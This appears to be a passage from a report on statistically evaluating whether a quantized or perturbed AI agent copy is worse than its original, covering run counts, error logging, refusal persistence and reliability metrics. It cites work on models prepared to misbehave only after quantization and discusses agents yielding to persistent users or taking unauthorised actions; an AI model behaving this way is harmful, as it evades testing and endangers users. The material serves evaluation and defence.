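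Each additional repeat reduces the variance of the score by less than the one before. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a test whose questions range evenly from no chance of a correct answer to certainty of one. Making two attempts per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and making four reduces it by half. Even unlimited attempts could remove only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. When two models attempt the same questions, much of that remainder cancels out of the comparison, so repeats stay useful for longer. For each task, the developer should average each model's repeats and subtract one average from the other, then analyse these per-task differences.

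Testing many copies, formats and tasks makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can correct for this across all the comparisons, including those a developer might not want to report.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends strongly on task length. Suppose a perturbation lowers step accuracy from 99% to 98%. The developer wants 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing changed. Without any benefit from pairing, Kotawala's formula gives the number of runs needed for each model:

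n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For tasks of H steps without recovery, they are 0.99^H and 0.98^H.

| Steps per task | Original succeeds | Copy succeeds | Runs per model | Steps per model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | about 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 243 | 2,430 |
| 69 | 50% | 25% | 54 | 3,700 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 176 | 52,800 |

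The test needs the fewest runs at 69 steps, of the lengths in the table. The minimum across all lengths is only slightly lower, at about 50 runs near 100 steps. At 300 steps both models nearly always fail, and the test needs 14 times as many steps in total as it does at 69. The 300-step figure is rough, because the formula works poorly when the copy would probably complete none of its 176 runs.

Checking every step lets the developer use some of the information in failed runs. In a 300-step task, an original with 99% step accuracy takes about 95 steps on average before it makes a mistake or finishes, and the copy takes about 50. The developer could therefore collect 2,300 checked steps per model from about 25 runs of the original and 46 of the copy, instead of 176 runs of each.

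That saving assumes steps are independent, which they usually aren't. Steps in one run share a history and a task, so a model that misunderstands the task may get many of them wrong. The usual correction multiplies the required number of steps by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of steps from each run and r is the correlation between them. With 69 steps per run and a correlation of only 0.05, the required number rises from 2,300 to about 10,200. If the correlation were 1, each run would count as a single observation.

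Clustering is a serious problem even in ordinary exams. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the test would need nine times as many questions to reach the precision that the naive error implied. Counting whole runs avoids the correlation between steps but not the correlation between repeated runs of one task. Jang and colleagues accounted for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping all four runs of each task together.

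A good set of task lengths would include one that the original model usually completes, one that it completes about half the time and one that it usually fails. The shorter versions should be the opening parts of the longer ones because, in Zhao's chains, identical steps could become harder inside a longer task. If the perturbed copy makes, say, twice as many errors per step as the original at every length, the extra steps alone explain its growing losses. If the ratio rises with length, the perturbation also makes long tasks harder in some other way. Restarting both models halfway, from a correct state and with a short history, can help separate the effect of the history from that of the later steps.

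### What to record in each run

Error rates are more useful when researchers measure each type of error separately. Jang and colleagues used the wording of error messages to distinguish calls to nonexistent tools from calls with an identifier that matched no record. Wrong tool names never occurred in the retail tasks, and wrong identifiers almost never occurred in the telecom ones. Software can prevent wrong tool names by restricting an agent to the names of real tools, but it has to look up an identifier to find out whether it matches a record.

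The log should distinguish a new mistake from a repeat of the same failed call, and it should include mistakes that produce no error message. After each action that changes a file or record, a program can compare the result with the changes the task allows. This check would have caught the agent that put the right texts in the wrong files.

The developer should also compare the two models' next actions on the same recorded histories, some from the original's runs and some from the copy's. This shows how much the perturbation changes single decisions, separately from how errors compound over a run.

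Jang and colleagues only rescored old runs, so the limit on failed calls still needs to be tested in new ones. Runs with limits of ten, five and two failed calls would show whether agents become more careful when they know they are allowed fewer mistakes.

### Testing refusal

Developers need to test the copy they will release, not just the original. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization, so tests of the original would miss the problem. If the quantized copy's refusals differ from the original's, comparing it with copies that have random errors of the same size, like those Kaya built, can help establish whether the pattern of rounding matters.

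The test should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) used 250 of these. The average refusal rate across all the models was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so an average over several models is a poor guide to any one of them.

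Long conversations can be an efficient way to measure refusal persistence. In the earlier example, the original has a 2% chance of giving in on each turn, and the copy has a 4% chance. Detecting that difference takes about 1,140 single requests per model, or about 72 conversations of up to 20 turns if every conversation carries the same risk. If half the conversations carry no risk and the rest carry twice the average, it takes about 216 conversations per model. The simulated user should react to the agent's replies, and the log should include any tool calls the agent made before refusing.

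### What general reliability measures miss

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes 12 measures in four groups, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives one calculation from each group.

| Group | What the measures cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, actions, their order and resource use across repeated runs | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate |
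| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Success with the change ÷ success without it, up to 1 |
| Predictability | How well an agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (confidence − result)² |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are | 1 − chance of a violation × average severity |

The evaluation covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs of each task. Accuracy had improved much more than reliability. Most models handled tool faults well, but rewording the instructions still caused failures. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide rare but severe violations.

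These measures could reveal some effects of a perturbation. For example, comparing the order of actions might expose a copy that has stopped testing its programs. But Rabanser and colleagues did not compare originals with perturbed copies, and several measures can stay the same while a copy gets worse. If a copy's success rate on every task falls from 80% to 20%, its consistency score remains 0.36, because it now fails as consistently as it used to succeed. If the copy always uses 50% more tokens, its resource consistency doesn't change, because that measure depends only on relative variation. A copy that succeeds half as often, both with and without tool faults, keeps the same robustness score.

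The measures also do not relate failures to the number of steps, and Rabanser and colleagues leave the accumulation of errors over long sessions to future work. Their safety tests check whether agents follow rules during legitimate tasks, such as verifying a customer's identity. The tests exclude adversarial attacks, so they do not measure whether an agent keeps refusing a user who persists. Developers can use these measures alongside a direct comparison of the two models, but not in place of it.

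### Cost, realism and final success

These evaluations need not be expensive for a moderately reliable agent. Hu's whole study took about 12 hours on one graphics card, and many agent benchmarks already record the tool calls needed to classify errors. Kübler and colleagues almost halved a large knowledge exam by removing questions that were unlikely to flip, while keeping most of those that did. Selecting recorded agent decisions in the same way could save money, but it would overstate the average flip rate and miss rare flips of confident decisions, so some of the sample should be random.

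Damage takes more steps to detect as agents improve. To detect a fall in step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.8%, the developer needs about 23,500 independent steps per model, compared with about 2,300 for a fall from 99% to 98%. It makes sense to start with recorded histories and short tasks, and to do long runs only if these reveal no unacceptable damage in the perturbed model.

Chains of arithmetic and simulated shops are poor predictors of how often a deployed agent will fail, but they let researchers change the length of a task while keeping everything else the same, and check each step exactly. Realistic benchmarks also have faults. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Artificial tasks are best for finding out why a copy fails, but estimating how often it will fail requires a sample of the agent's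 actual work. Blagojevich and Sunderland found more flips on their own private business data than on public tests for every quantized copy, apparently because the models were less confident on the private data.

The most serious objection to measuring error rates is that users care whether the agent finishes the job, not how many of its calls failed. This is largely right for a coding agent that works on a separate copy of the files, runs tests and leaves the final decision to a person. The developer can then judge the perturbed model mainly by its final success rate over all tasks, along with its time and cost. Error rates are still a useful warning, because the retries that keep the success rate up may not be possible under a stricter limit or a shorter deadline.

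Grading only the final state is wrong for an agent that sends payments, deletes records or answers dangerous requests. A correct final state doesn't undo a private message sent to the wrong customer along the way. The developer should count a run as failed if it contains any unauthorised or harmful action, whatever happens afterwards. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains such an action, the developer needs about 3,000 independent runs without a single case. If the developer can't do that many runs, the agent should need a person's approval or a separate software check before it takes an irreversible action.
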